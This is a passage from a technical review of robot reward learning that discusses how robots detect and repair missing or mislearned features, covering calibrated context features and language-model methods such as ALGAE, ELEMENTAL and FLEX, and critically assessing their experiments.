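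They then recruited 36 people, twelve for each of three kinds of question, and again got more accurate rewards with the full method. Its users did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who gave only overall comparisons. People who judged each feature but gave no description did take longer (p = 0.03), which is odd because the full method asks for the same judgments plus a description. Twelve people per group may therefore be too few to settle how much work the full method adds.

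The method teaches the robot which listed features matter, but it can't add a missing one. The woman behind the laptop might choose a path and explain that it stays further from her body. If the robot found no match on its list and treated every listed feature as irrelevant, it would swap all of them. The swapped comparison would contradict the original, so the two would cancel out and her answer would no longer raise the weight on the laptop. If the language model instead took distance to the laptop as the closest match, the robot would learn the wrong weight with her apparent approval.

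## Telling a missing feature from a badly learned one

When a push wastes a lot of effort, Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask for feature traces, on the assumption that it lacks a feature. But the robot may already have the feature and have learned a version that works in only one setting. Suppose someone taught it closeness to the laptop while the laptop stood in the middle of the table. The laptop never moved, so the network could put every trace in the right order by measuring closeness to the middle of the table. If the laptop is later moved to the left and the robot carries a cup over it, the person pushes the arm away. The feature responds only to the middle of the table, so it is zero before and after the push, and the estimated confidence, β̂, is as low as if the robot had never learned about laptops.

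### What the wrong repair costs

The person has to teach the robot a missing feature. If the robot already has the feature but it responds to the wrong place, the robot can reuse what it learned once it knows where the laptop went, without any teaching from the person.

A robot that asks for a new feature when it should have moved an old one ends up with a near-duplicate. The person spends time on another set of traces, and the robot still avoids an empty patch in the middle of the table. If the new feature also measures closeness to a place, the laptop's next move will require a third feature. If it measures closeness to the laptop instead, both features respond when someone puts the laptop back in the middle, and the robot penalizes closeness twice. Pushes there can correct the sum of the two weights but not how that sum is divided between them.

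The opposite mistake, treating a missing feature as a badly learned one, can damage a feature that works. Suppose the robot has correctly learned a feature about a vase in the middle of the table, and a woman next to the moved laptop pushes the cup away from her body. If the robot attaches that feature to the laptop instead, it stops protecting the vase and still can't measure the cup's distance from her body.

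### Moving the path back to the laptop's old position

Lourenço and colleagues designed a test to tell a missing feature from a badly learned one. The robot measures how far each object has moved since training but plans with its features unchanged. If nobody pushes the arm, the robot leaves the features as they are. If someone pushes the arm and β̂ is high, the robot updates the weights as usual. It runs the test only when β̂ is low.

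The robot then takes its planned path and the path bent by the push, and shifts both by the distance from the laptop's new position back to its old one. The shifted paths pass the old position just as the real paths passed the new one. For each feature, the robot then estimates β̂ as it does for an ordinary push, by comparing the actual push, u, with the smallest equivalent one, u*. The only difference is that u* now has to reproduce the change in the feature sums between the two shifted paths. With the numbers from the earlier example (k = 7, λ = 1 and |u|² = 10), the results might look like this:

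| Feature and path | Smallest equivalent push, squared | β̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop feature, real path | 0 | 0.35 |
| Vase feature, real path | 0 | 0.35 |
| Laptop feature, shifted path | 9 | 3.5 |
| Vase feature, shifted path | 0 | 0.35 |

A high β̂ on the shifted path indicates that the feature belongs to the object that moved. From then on, the robot calculates the feature as if the hand and the laptop were both where they were in training. The feature may also depend on the arm's other joints, so the robot works out which joint angles would put the hand in the shifted position. It then uses the original push to update the weights, and replans. If β̂ is low for every feature on the shifted path, the robot treats a feature as missing and asks the person to teach it.

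The researchers demonstrated this on a simulated JACO arm with a laptop and a vase, using a cursor to push the arm. The robot had learned one feature for each object but didn't know which feature went with which object. After the laptop moved, both feature sums were zero along the planned path and the bent one. On the shifted paths, the push lowered the laptop feature's sum from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature's sum stayed at zero. The smallest equivalent push was zero for the vase feature and equal to the actual push for the laptop feature, so the robot moved the laptop feature to the new position.

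This is more an illustration than an evaluation, because Lourenço and colleagues don't report how often the diagnosis is right and include no trial in which the feature was really missing. The push was also ideal, with u* equal to u, so the formula for β̂ divides by zero and gives an infinite result. A person pushing a real seven-joint arm would almost always waste some effort.

### When the test would misjudge

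This test can also fail in the example of the woman behind the laptop. Suppose the laptop and her chair have both moved to the left, and she pushes the cup away from her body. Her push also moves the cup efficiently away from the laptop, so the shifted laptop feature explains it. The robot moves that feature, perhaps correctly, but doesn't discover that it lacks a feature for her body.

If the robot doesn't know which object moved, Lourenço and colleagues suggest trying the shift for each training object until one fits. They also suggest copying features to new objects, so if the laptop feature would explain a push near a mobile phone, the robot adds a copy for the phone. But each extra comparison adds another chance of a coincidental match. Suppose a push about a missing feature has a 5% chance of matching any one shifted feature. A robot with four features and three possible shifts for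 each makes twelve comparisons. If these are independent, it has a 46% chance of finding at least one false match.

The robot can also call a feature missing when it isn't, because it concludes this whenever every other explanation fails. A clumsy push could cause this mistake, and so could one that corrects two things at once, since the test assumes that people correct one feature at a time. The test only shifts paths, so the robot may not recognise a laptop that someone has turned around. The test also doesn't cover features learned badly from too little data or people who don't fit the Boltzmann model, which the researchers leave to future work. The cutoff between a low and a high β̂ needs tuning in advance, and the researchers suggest a higher cutoff where a wrong guess would be dangerous.

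Engineers can prevent some of these faults by giving the network the hand's position relative to each object. Moving the laptop left then changes the input in the same way as moving the hand right. One model in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* takes this input, and it was the only one that learned a consistent laptop feature whether the arm or the laptop moved in the traces. However, someone has to choose the relations manually.

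*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses a related fault, in which a robot has learned the right preference but assigns arbitrary rewards to objects it has never seen. A language model compares a person's demonstrations with other paths and summarises the person's intent, such as packing art supplies. In a new scene, the model picks out the objects that matter for that intent, and the robot treats modelling clay, for example, as if it were the paintbrush from its training. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the meaning of their names. However, the method leaves the old reward unchanged and depends on it being sufficient, so it can't help if the person cares about something that the reward never measured.

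### A laptop that matters only when the cup is full

Some faults don't lower β̂. Suppose a person pushes the arm away from the laptop when the cup is full, but back onto the direct path when it is empty. Every push is an efficient way to change the distance to the laptop, so the robot learns from all of them. If each push changes the laptop sum by 2 and α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2 with a full cup and falls by 0.2 with an empty one, and never settles.

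In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) argue that the preference stays the same in such cases. The person cares as much as ever about protecting the laptop, but an empty cup can't harm it. Their method therefore inserts a *calibrated feature* between each feature and its weight. This small neural network takes the feature's value and the whole state, and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of these new values, so the weight on laptop distance can stay the same when someone fills the cup.

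To simulate people's answers, the researchers wrote down what the calibrated values should be. Their formula for laptop distance gives the following values, where 1 means the robot fully respects the feature.

| Cup | Half the maximum distance | 70% | 90% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% full | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Half full | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Full | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 |

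With a weight of 0.8, moving from 90% of the maximum distance to the maximum adds about 0.70 to the reward when the cup is full and nothing when it is empty.

### Learning the calibration from comparisons

To learn each calibration, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a particular feature, given the context. For laptop distance, the person might choose the state with an empty mug over one with a full mug dangerously close to the laptop. The person can also call the states equal, for example when the feature is distance to a stove and the stove is off in both.

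Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, as with feature traces, but applies it to the calibrated values. An answer of "equal" counts as half a vote for each state and carries ten times the weight of other answers. The network has no labels for which parts of the state form the context, so it must learn this from the answers. Once the calibrated features are trained, the robot learns their weights from ordinary preference comparisons between states.

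Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this in three simulated environments with a Jaco arm. Each state consisted of 23 numbers, two of which described the context.

| Environment | Features | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted block | Distance to stove, distance to laptop, height above table | Stove heat, block weight |
| Cup | Distance to stove, distance to laptop, angle of cup | Stove heat, fullness of cup |
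| Utensil | Distance to stove, distance to person, how directly the utensil points at the person | Stove heat, sharpness of utensil |

The alternative methods had to pick up the effects of context from general preferences. One trained a shared network on 10, 25 or 50 different rewards at once, and another trained a network on a single reward. Every method first received the same number of simulated answers, 100 when context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three. Each then learned ten new rewards from a few more comparisons. These are the percentages of test comparisons that the learned rewards predicted correctly when context affected all three features:

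| Environment | Calibrated, 5 comparisons | Best alternative, 5 comparisons | Calibrated, 10 comparisons | Best alternative, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted block | 80.8 | 74.2 | 84.8 | 77.3 |
| Cup | 80.7 | 71.4 | 82.4 | 72.6 |
| Utensil | 79.3 | 75.4 | 82.3 | 77.5 |

When context affected only one feature, the advantage ranged from 5.3 to 14.9 percentage points. In that experiment the researchers specified which feature it was, so all 100 questions could concern it. The simulated people's rewards were also weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes. Neither experiment included a robot that used the same three features without calibration, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from starting with a suitable list of features.

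The networks also had trouble learning that a feature doesn't matter at all in some contexts. For example, distance from the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling, which can miss important states. If the cup's fullness can take any value from 0 to 1, a randomly sampled state will almost never have a completely empty cup.

### What twelve people taught

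In a user study, twelve people taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect the distance to keep from it. They answered 100 questions for each feature, which the researchers expected to take eight to ten minutes. They then inspected four versions of each feature without knowing which was which, and rated how well each matched their preference on a scale from 4 to 28.

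| Answers used | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the original feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

All the calibrated versions were rated significantly higher than the original feature, and versions calibrated with 50 answers were rated significantly higher than those with 25. Going from 50 to 100 answers brought only a small gain, which was not significant. The ratings were of pictures of the learned features, not of a robot doing a task. The researchers also told participants which part of the context to teach, so nobody had to notice that sharpness or heat was the problem.

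Participants wanted different things. Half said only that sharper utensils should stay further away, while the others added details such as a zone around the person that no utensil should enter. One participant wanted the robot's hand to stay further from a hotter stove, except when it held a spatula.

### Context as a missing feature

A context effect can also be described as a missing feature. If φ is the original feature and φ′ the calibrated one, then

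w × φ′ = w × φ + w × (φ′ − φ)

The difference φ′ − φ is a feature that the original list lacks. A robot with only φ therefore has the wrong hypothesis space, like the robot that can't measure distance to the woman's body. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010) treats such cases as missing features. Its algorithm builds new features by joining simple conditions with a logical "and", which could yield "near the laptop and the cup is full".

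The choice of description affects how much data the robot needs. Suppose the cup has four levels of fullness and the robot uses a separate laptop feature for each level. If the person later cares twice as much about the laptop, the robot must relearn four weights. With a calibrated feature it must relearn only one, because the effect of fullness stays the same. This reduction is plausible when one person gives the robot several tasks. It is less certain across different people. Participants in the user study disagreed about the context effects themselves, so the robot may need another 50 questions per feature for each new user.

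Four separate weights are easier to check, because each one measures how much the laptop matters at one level of fullness. The single weight on a calibrated feature is hard to interpret without seeing how the network changes the feature. Participants could see this by moving a slider through the contexts and watching the values change, but the researchers acknowledge that such visualizations work less well for rotations.

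The context can also be an input to the feature itself. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the researchers taught a robot to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. They made equal numbers of traces with an open and a closed cup, and marked the closed-cup traces "no preference", so training pushed all the states in each of those traces towards the same value. A network that received no information about the cup learned the same feature for both cups. Two networks that represented the scene as a graph of objects had almost no error with the closed cup. This method doesn't require an original feature to calibrate, but the person has to give traces for contexts where they have no preference as well as for those where they do.

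All of these methods need the state to include the context. If the robot can't sense how full the cup is, it can't use fullness to calibrate the laptop feature or to build a new one. The person's changing reactions will look like noise, and the robot will settle on a compromise that is too careless with full cups and too cautious with empty ones.

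## Language models that propose the missing feature

Feature traces, similarity questions and calibration all require extra work from the person. A robot could instead build the missing feature itself from demonstrations it already has or from a short remark.

### Building features from supplied parts

In the mid-2000s, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues used an early method of this kind, MMPBoost, to teach robots where to drive (*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*). The robot fits weights on its current features to a person's example path, then plans the best path under those weights. If the features are inadequate, the two paths differ. The robot then trains a classifier to distinguish places on its own path from places on the person's, adds the classifier's output as a new feature, and repeats. In one test, the robot had little more than a greyscale overhead photograph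 and five blurred copies of it. No weighted sum of these explained the routes a person had drawn, so the robot planned almost straight lines. The first feature MMPBoost added was largely a road detector.

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) compared MMPBoost with their own algorithm, which joins supplied conditions with a logical "and", in a simulated highway test published alongside *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm mispredicted a law-abiding driver 22.9% of the time, while MMPBoost did so 27.2% of the time, no better than the 27.0% for the same method without added features. The researchers attribute MMPBoost's result to the many irrelevant measurements in the simulation. Its classifier uses only the person's path and the robot's, so any incidental difference between them can end up in the new feature.

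*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) added a prior that favours combinations of only a few conditions. Choi and Kim tested their method in a grid of coloured objects where the true reward depended on the distances to two of the colours. It found four features, while the 2010 algorithm produced 21. Two of the four still included the distance to a third colour, which had no effect on the reward. Choi and Kim state that they assume an expert has supplied every condition that might matter.

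In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) avoided that assumption by generating candidate features from the raw state, including products of two or three variables. This gave compact rewards for simulated walking robots. But few people would recognise a product of joint angles as something they care about. The researchers also warn that, with few demonstrations, some candidates correlate with the behaviour by chance.

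People tend to worry about hot coffee near laptops and other people, but none of these methods uses that knowledge. A language model can use such general knowledge to propose candidate features. It can also name each feature and write the code that computes it, so a person can check both. But the code can only use information in the robot's state, so if the state doesn't include the position of the woman behind the laptop, the code can't compute the distance to her.

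### Contrasting a demonstration with the robot's plan

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALGAE, a method that follows much the same cycle as MMPBoost but uses a language model, GPT-4o, in place of the classifier.

The robot starts with an incomplete list of features, fits their weights to the demonstrations using the Boltzmann model, and plans the best path under those weights. It then gives GPT-4o a description of the task and the scene, the names of the listed features, and two paths written as numbers, with the demonstration labeled correct and the robot's own path labeled incorrect. GPT-4o has to name one new feature that explains what the demonstration did better, and in a second query it writes code for that feature. The robot adds the feature to its list, refits all the weights to the same demonstrations,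 and plans again. If more than one feature is missing, the next round can find another.

Suppose the robot's feature list contains only height above the table, and the woman demonstrates a path that keeps the cup away from her. The robot plans a low path that passes close to her. Given both paths and her position, the language model might propose distance to the person as a feature. It doesn't have to specify how much this distance matters, or even whether she wants more or less of it. Refitting gives the feature a positive weight because the distance summed along the demonstrated path is larger than the sum along the robot's path.

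Formally, the method looks for the features and weights that maximise

P(features, weights | demonstrations)

by changing one while holding the other fixed. With the features fixed, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With the weights fixed, the model's answer stands in for the most probable feature list. The robot shows the model a planned path rather than the weights because Peng and colleagues expect the model to interpret a path more easily. But the model doesn't calculate the probability in the formula, so nothing guarantees that its proposal increases it.

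### A stopping rule that uses the answer

The cycle ends when the robot's path is close enough to the demonstration. To measure closeness, Peng and colleagues computed the *true* features of both paths, including those the robot lacked, and took the straight-line distance between the two sets of values. This example shows how much that helps:

| Path | Distance to laptop | Height | Distance to the woman |
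|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Robot's plan | 12 | 11 | 8 |

Measured on all three features, the paths are 6 units apart, so the robot keeps looking. Measured on only the first two, they are 0 apart, so a robot that lacked the third would stop. So in the experiments, the researchers gave the robot information about the missing feature that it wouldn't have in a home. They acknowledge this and suggest that, ideally, a person would judge whether the robot's behaviour is right.

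A robot could also compare its hand positions along the two paths, which doesn't require knowing the true features. It would need to allow for harmless differences, such as people's tendency to lower the cup gradually rather than at once. ALGAE's prompt doesn't let the model answer that no feature is missing, so the robot could keep adding features to explain how people naturally move.

### What ALGAE recovered

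The researchers tested ALGAE in three small grid worlds, on a simulated JACO arm with a cup, and on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After the learning phase, they moved either the goal or the relevant object and scored the robot's new path from 0 (the worst possible under the true reward) to 1 (the best).

In the grid worlds, where the missing feature concerned a stove, lava or water, ALGAE scored 0.99 or 1.00 every time. These are the results for the arm after the relevant object had moved:

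| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Reward learned from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Angle of cup | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Peng and colleagues found that when the model listed features without seeing a contrast between two paths, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. On the Spot robot, which worked in a cluttered room, those lists included the distance to every object, and ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation. ALGAE also improved over successive rounds when two features were missing.

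The paper's statement that ALGAE did better on every feature is too strong. For distance to a person, ALGAE only tied with the model that also set the weights, and when the goal moved instead, the scores were 0.66 and 0.67. Distance to a person was also ALGAE's lowest-scoring feature, although the prompt named only two objects, the person and the laptop. The scores don't show whether the language model proposed the wrong feature, wrote poor code for the right one, or left the robot with a feature whose weight was hard to learn.

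### Writing the whole list from images

ALGAE gives the model long lists of coordinates. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025) argue in *ELEMENTAL* that this limits ALGAE to simple tasks, and that ALGAE also depends on prompts written for each task and on a list missing only one or two features. They describe its tasks as shorter than five steps, although the JACO arm's paths had 21. Their own method starts without any features. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives the code of the simulated environment, a description of the task and pictures of a demonstration. For a walking robot, a single image shows successive poses. For an arm opening a cabinet, the pictures show four key moments selected by experts. The model then writes a function that returns all the features at once.

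Inverse reinforcement learning then sets the weights. The robot trains on its current reward, compares its behaviour with the demonstrations, and changes the weights in proportion to

average feature sums in the demonstrations − average feature sums in the robot's behaviour

If the demonstrations have an average laptop distance of 12 and the robot's is 10, the weight on laptop distance rises. The model then receives both sets of sums and revises its function, and the process repeats.

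This comparison uses only the features the model has already written. The weights stop changing when the sums agree, so after a perfect fit the model would have no difference to correct, even if the robot still passed too close to the woman. Real fits are imperfect, however, and removing the revisions lowered scores on all nine simulated tasks, for example from 22.97 to 0.02 on turning an object with a robotic hand. Bad features that prevent the robot from learning at all probably show up clearly in the sums, but a missing feature that rises and falls with a listed one may not.

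Chen and colleagues used five demonstrations per task, produced by trained programs rather than people. They mainly compared ELEMENTAL with EUREKA, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward, including the weights, from a text description. ELEMENTAL did better on eight of the nine tasks, and its average improvement across all nine was 42.3%. That average counts one task as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced code that ran for it, and all the scores are the best of three attempts. ELEMENTAL took about two and a half times as long as EUREKA.

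The researchers also replaced the pictures with text, as in ALGAE, and scores fell on every task. They had to build this version inside their own system, so the result isn't a direct comparison of the two methods. In another test, they gave the model pictures of random behaviour while still fitting the weights to good demonstrations. The score fell from 0.36 to 0 on the cabinet task but rose from 233.92 to 269.46 on balancing a pole. The model seems to have obtained useful features from the environment's code and the task description without seeing what the demonstrator did, at least on the simpler task.

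*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a language model write the entire reward from demonstrations, without separately fitting weights. It keeps several versions of the code and has the model correct them using states they score incorrectly. It also trains an agent on the best version and adds the agent's behaviour as negative examples. These examples could expose a reward that looks right on the demonstrations but fails once a robot optimises it, like the one that led a robot to carry a spoon past a person's mouth. GRACE used about 2,000 model calls per task on simulated walking and hopping robots, far more than proposing one feature requires.

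### Correcting the robot in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a method that gives the person a more direct role by changing the features in response to typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX uses demonstrations only to learn the weights.

The robot carries out its current plan, and the person describes what is wrong with it. GPT-4o receives this correction, the original instruction, earlier corrections, a description of the scene and the names of the current features. FLEX can then make as many as three kinds of edit.

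ADD first has the model check whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, the model proposes one new feature and writes code for it. To discourage unnecessary additions, the prompt explicitly allows the model to add nothing and warns it not to propose a feature merely because an object is in the scene. The check gives only a yes or a no, so unlike β it doesn't show how close the decision was.

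GENERALIZE widens a feature that is too specific. The model summarises the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, then decides for each feature whether that purpose applies to other objects. If someone wants to protect a laptop from coffee, distance to the laptop can become distance to electronic devices. The scene description must list the relevant properties. In the paper's example, the laptop and the phone are both labelled "electronic" and "metal", so the model must choose the property that explains the danger.

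MASK removes features that no longer matter. The model considers one feature at a time because this gave more consistent answers than asking for the whole list at once.

The edits always run in this order, so that FLEX can generalise a feature it has just added and then decide whether to keep the final version. After editing the list, the robot learns new weights from demonstrations and plans again.

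FLEX assumes that a correction depends only on which features matter, not how much they matter. This keeps learning features separate from learning weights, but discards the correction's information about the weights. If the person types "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", the list already contains the right feature, and the robot has to learn the higher weight from demonstrations.

### Whether all three edits are necessary

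The researchers first tested FLEX in seven grid-world scenarios, each designed to need a different combination of edits. They compared it with ALGAE, a single query that rewrites the whole list, and a method that starts with a long list and filters it. Other researchers have also used language models to filter a given list. Scores again run from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | Filtering a long list | Single query |
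|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| GENERALIZE | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MASK | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ADD and GENERALIZE | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ADD and MASK | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| MASK and GENERALIZE | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

They conclude that all three edits are necessary. The evidence is strongest for GENERALIZE, since no other method scored above 0.83 in any scenario that needed it. The evidence for MASK is weaker, because ALGAE scored 0.95 without removing anything when MASK was the only edit needed. When ADD was needed as well, ALGAE's score fell to 0.59, but the single query reached 0.99 without separate steps. A more direct test would have run FLEX with one edit switched off at a time.

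The scenarios also assume that one kind of response is right when the correction is ambiguous. Two of them start with the same features, distance to the goal and distance to the fridge, and use the same correction, "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The expected response is to replace the fridge with the stove in one scenario and with all heat sources in the other. The model can't determine from the feature list and the correction which edit the person wants. The scene might help, and if the stove were its only heat source, both edits would lead to the same behaviour. In a kitchen that also has a kettle, the robot would have to guess or ask.

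### Five corrections in a row

The next experiment used a simulated seven-joint Franka arm in three tasks: carrying coffee near electronics, a lit candle near paper, and a bowling ball near fragile objects. Each task had five stages. The objects around the robot changed between stages, but the robot kept its feature list.

In the coffee task, the person wants to protect electronic devices but starts by mistakenly saying "Go near the bowl." FLEX adds a bowl feature. When a laptop appears, the person objects to the risk of a spill. Next, the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the mistaken feature pulls the cup towards the laptop, and the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl. In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps with the laptop. A robot that only measures distance to the laptop avoids both, so the person sees nothing wrong. When the laptop disappears in the last stage, this robot carries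 coffee over the phone.

The researchers report that FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well at every stage, while the other methods did worse as corrections accumulated. They designed the sequence to require every kind of edit at some point, which favours a system that can make all three kinds. It is still a good test of whether a robot can remove a feature it should never have added, which matters more as the list of features grows.

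Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the filtering method, with a different task for each method. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for doing the task correctly (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They also rated FLEX higher than the filtering method for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). Differences in ease of use and collaboration were not significant.

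The participants watched a simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. However, nobody corrected the physical robot and then watched it respond. The researchers also chose the preferences and showed participants the path to teach, so the study tested whether ordinary people can describe a visible difference, not whether they can put their own concerns into words.

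### A mismatch or a sentence

ALGAE looks for a missing feature when a demonstration differs from the robot's plan, and FLEX looks for one when the listed features don't cover what a person has typed. When the woman is in her original seat behind the laptop, a robot that has wrongly learned to avoid the laptop may plan almost the path she would demonstrate. ALGAE would then find no mismatch unless it measured closeness with the true features, as it did in the experiments. She probably wouldn't type a correction for FLEX either, since the robot appears to be doing what she wants. The phone lying over the laptop creates the same problem.

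The two methods differ once she changes seats and the robot brings coffee towards her. From new demonstrations alone, the robot might infer that she wants the cup near the laptop, which would remove the mismatch without adding a feature. If she types "Keep the coffee away from me", her sentence directly supports proposing distance to a person as a feature, even if a weight on the laptop could also explain her path. Her sentence can therefore separate two explanations that β can't distinguish when both fit.

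A vaguer sentence, such as "Be careful with the coffee there", is less useful because the model could treat distance to the laptop as already covering it. A sentence can also be wrong, as the request to go near the bowl shows, whereas the person's demonstrations might have revealed that the bowl didn't matter. Combining the two would help, since a robot could provisionally accept a feature from a sentence and remove it if varied demonstrations later gave it a weight near zero.

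The researchers also tested each FLEX edit separately on the seven grid scenarios, 105 runs in all, and counted a run as an error if its result differed from the expected one.

| Edit | Errors in 105 trials | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | 9 | 8.6% |
| GENERALIZE | 6 | 5.7% |
| MASK | 4 | 3.8% |

The figure for ADD includes both missed features and unnecessary or incorrect ones, so it isn't the rate at which the sufficiency check overlooks a gap. If errors were independent, about 17% of corrections and about 61% of sequences of five corrections would include at least one wrong edit. FLEX scored much better in the full grid test than one would expect from these rates, so some errors may have little effect on behaviour, or a later edit may repair them. The error rates are for GPT-4o, which ALGAE had also used two years earlier, and newer models may have different ones.

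### Features that fit by accident

One demonstration provides almost no protection against a wrong feature. The weight on a new feature can be positive or negative, so any feature whose sum differs between the demonstration and the robot's plan can be made to favour the demonstration. A feature fits several demonstrations only if it differs in the same direction in all of them. If an unrelated feature is equally likely to be higher or lower in each demonstration than in the robot's plan, independently of the others, it fits all n demonstrations with probability 2 × (½)ⁿ.

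| Demonstrations | One unrelated feature fits them all | At least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 6% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

With the three demonstrations that Peng and colleagues collected for each Spot task, a search through ten unrelated candidates would therefore nearly always find one that fits. ALGAE instead relies on the language model to propose sensible features. This removes absurd candidates, but a plausible feature can fit by accident just as easily as an absurd one. Distance to the laptop is an obvious proposal for a robot carrying coffee, and it fits the woman's demonstrations well while she sits in her original seat. The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, but ten demonstrations given in the same room with the same objects in place would not be.

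ALGAE checks each new reward on the same demonstrations it used to fit the weights. The researchers computed their scores after moving the objects, which is a much better test, but they had the true reward to compare with. A home robot without the true reward could instead hold out one demonstration from a different arrangement of objects and check whether the new feature helps predict it.

### Code that runs but measures the wrong thing

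Running without errors is the easiest requirement for a feature's code to meet. About 80% of ELEMENTAL's feature functions ran without errors in the first round, compared with less than half of EUREKA's complete rewards. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o is better at writing features than whole rewards. The correlation between the finished reward, with its fitted weights, and the true reward was at least 0.85 on seven tasks, but 0.58 and 0.31 on the two robotic-hand tasks. So a feature's code can run, and even support some learning, when the reward built on it measures the task poorly.

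FLEX reduces the chance of coding errors by giving the model two finished examples and the positions of the relevant numbers in the robot's state. One example measures how far the hand enters a zone of 0.4 metres around each matching object, then averages over the objects. Suppose a feature written this way covers all electronics, and the hand is 0.1 metres from a laptop. With no other device on the table, the feature's value is 0.3. If someone puts a phone at the far end of the table, the value falls to 0.15, although the hand is just as close to the laptop. With the same weight, the robot is then half as cautious about the laptop, which a person who reads the name "distance to electronics" would probably not expect.

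The person could check the new feature with a feature trace, moving the arm away from the laptop once so the robot can test whether the feature changes steadily in the expected direction. Repeating the trace with the phone on the table would also reveal the averaging problem, because the same movement would give smaller values. This takes much less work than teaching the feature from scratch, since the robot only needs to test code it already has.

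### Concerns the model doesn't expect

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only when the model's expectations match what the person wants. Their prompt for Spot even required a feature that made sense for the goal. *ELEMENTAL* offers some evidence that a model can depart from the usual version of a task when instructed to. When Chen and colleagues changed a four-legged robot's task from running forwards to running backwards, their method scored 9.30 and EUREKA scored 5.62. But they specified the new goal explicitly, and running backwards is not a concern particular to one person.

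The FLEX paper likewise predicts that its method will break down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which none of its experiments included. In all three Franka tasks, the robot had to protect objects that most people would protect, and the wooden bowl, the fork and the napkin were distractors.

Suppose a user's bowl was a gift from his grandmother, and he steers the coffee cup around it on a path that also passes a laptop. ALGAE's model would probably attribute the detour to the laptop. With FLEX, he could type "Keep the coffee away from the bowl", and ADD would have a good chance of proposing the right feature. GENERALIZE might then extend his concern to everything wooden or to all the dishes, because the scene description lists the bowl's material and type but not who gave it to him.

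## Features that were listed but barely taught

A robot may carry coffee too close to a laptop even though its features already include a correct measure of distance to the laptop. The weight on that feature may be near zero because the person was concentrating on keeping the cup upright during the demonstrations. The robot then needs more evidence about this feature, but ALGAE and FLEX look for a new one to add. The test with a single β for all features won't flag these demonstrations, because a near-zero weight on laptop distance fits them well.

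### One β for each feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, and the demonstrations depend only on the product of this β and the feature's weight. In the earlier two-path example, the detour adds 2 to the laptop sum and 1 to the height sum. Suppose five people all give height a weight of −0.6 and attend to it with a β of 1, but differ on the laptop.

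| Person | Weight on laptop | β for laptop | Product | Chance of picking the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares and attends | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 73% |
| Cares but is busy with the cup | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Cares but attends only a little | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 45% |
| Cares a little and attends | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 45% |

No number of demonstrations would let the robot tell the second person from the third, or the fourth from the fifth. Fixing the length of the weights at one solved a similar problem when there was only one β. With k features, the demonstrations determine at most k products of a weight and a β, and weights of length one plus a single β also amount to k unknowns. With a β for each feature there are 2k − 1 unknowns, so the demonstrations can't determine them all when k is above one.

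Ordinary inference assumes the person attended to everything, so it takes a product of zero to mean a weight of zero. With only ten demonstrations it may not even get zero, since paths chosen for other reasons can happen to pass more often on one side of the laptop.

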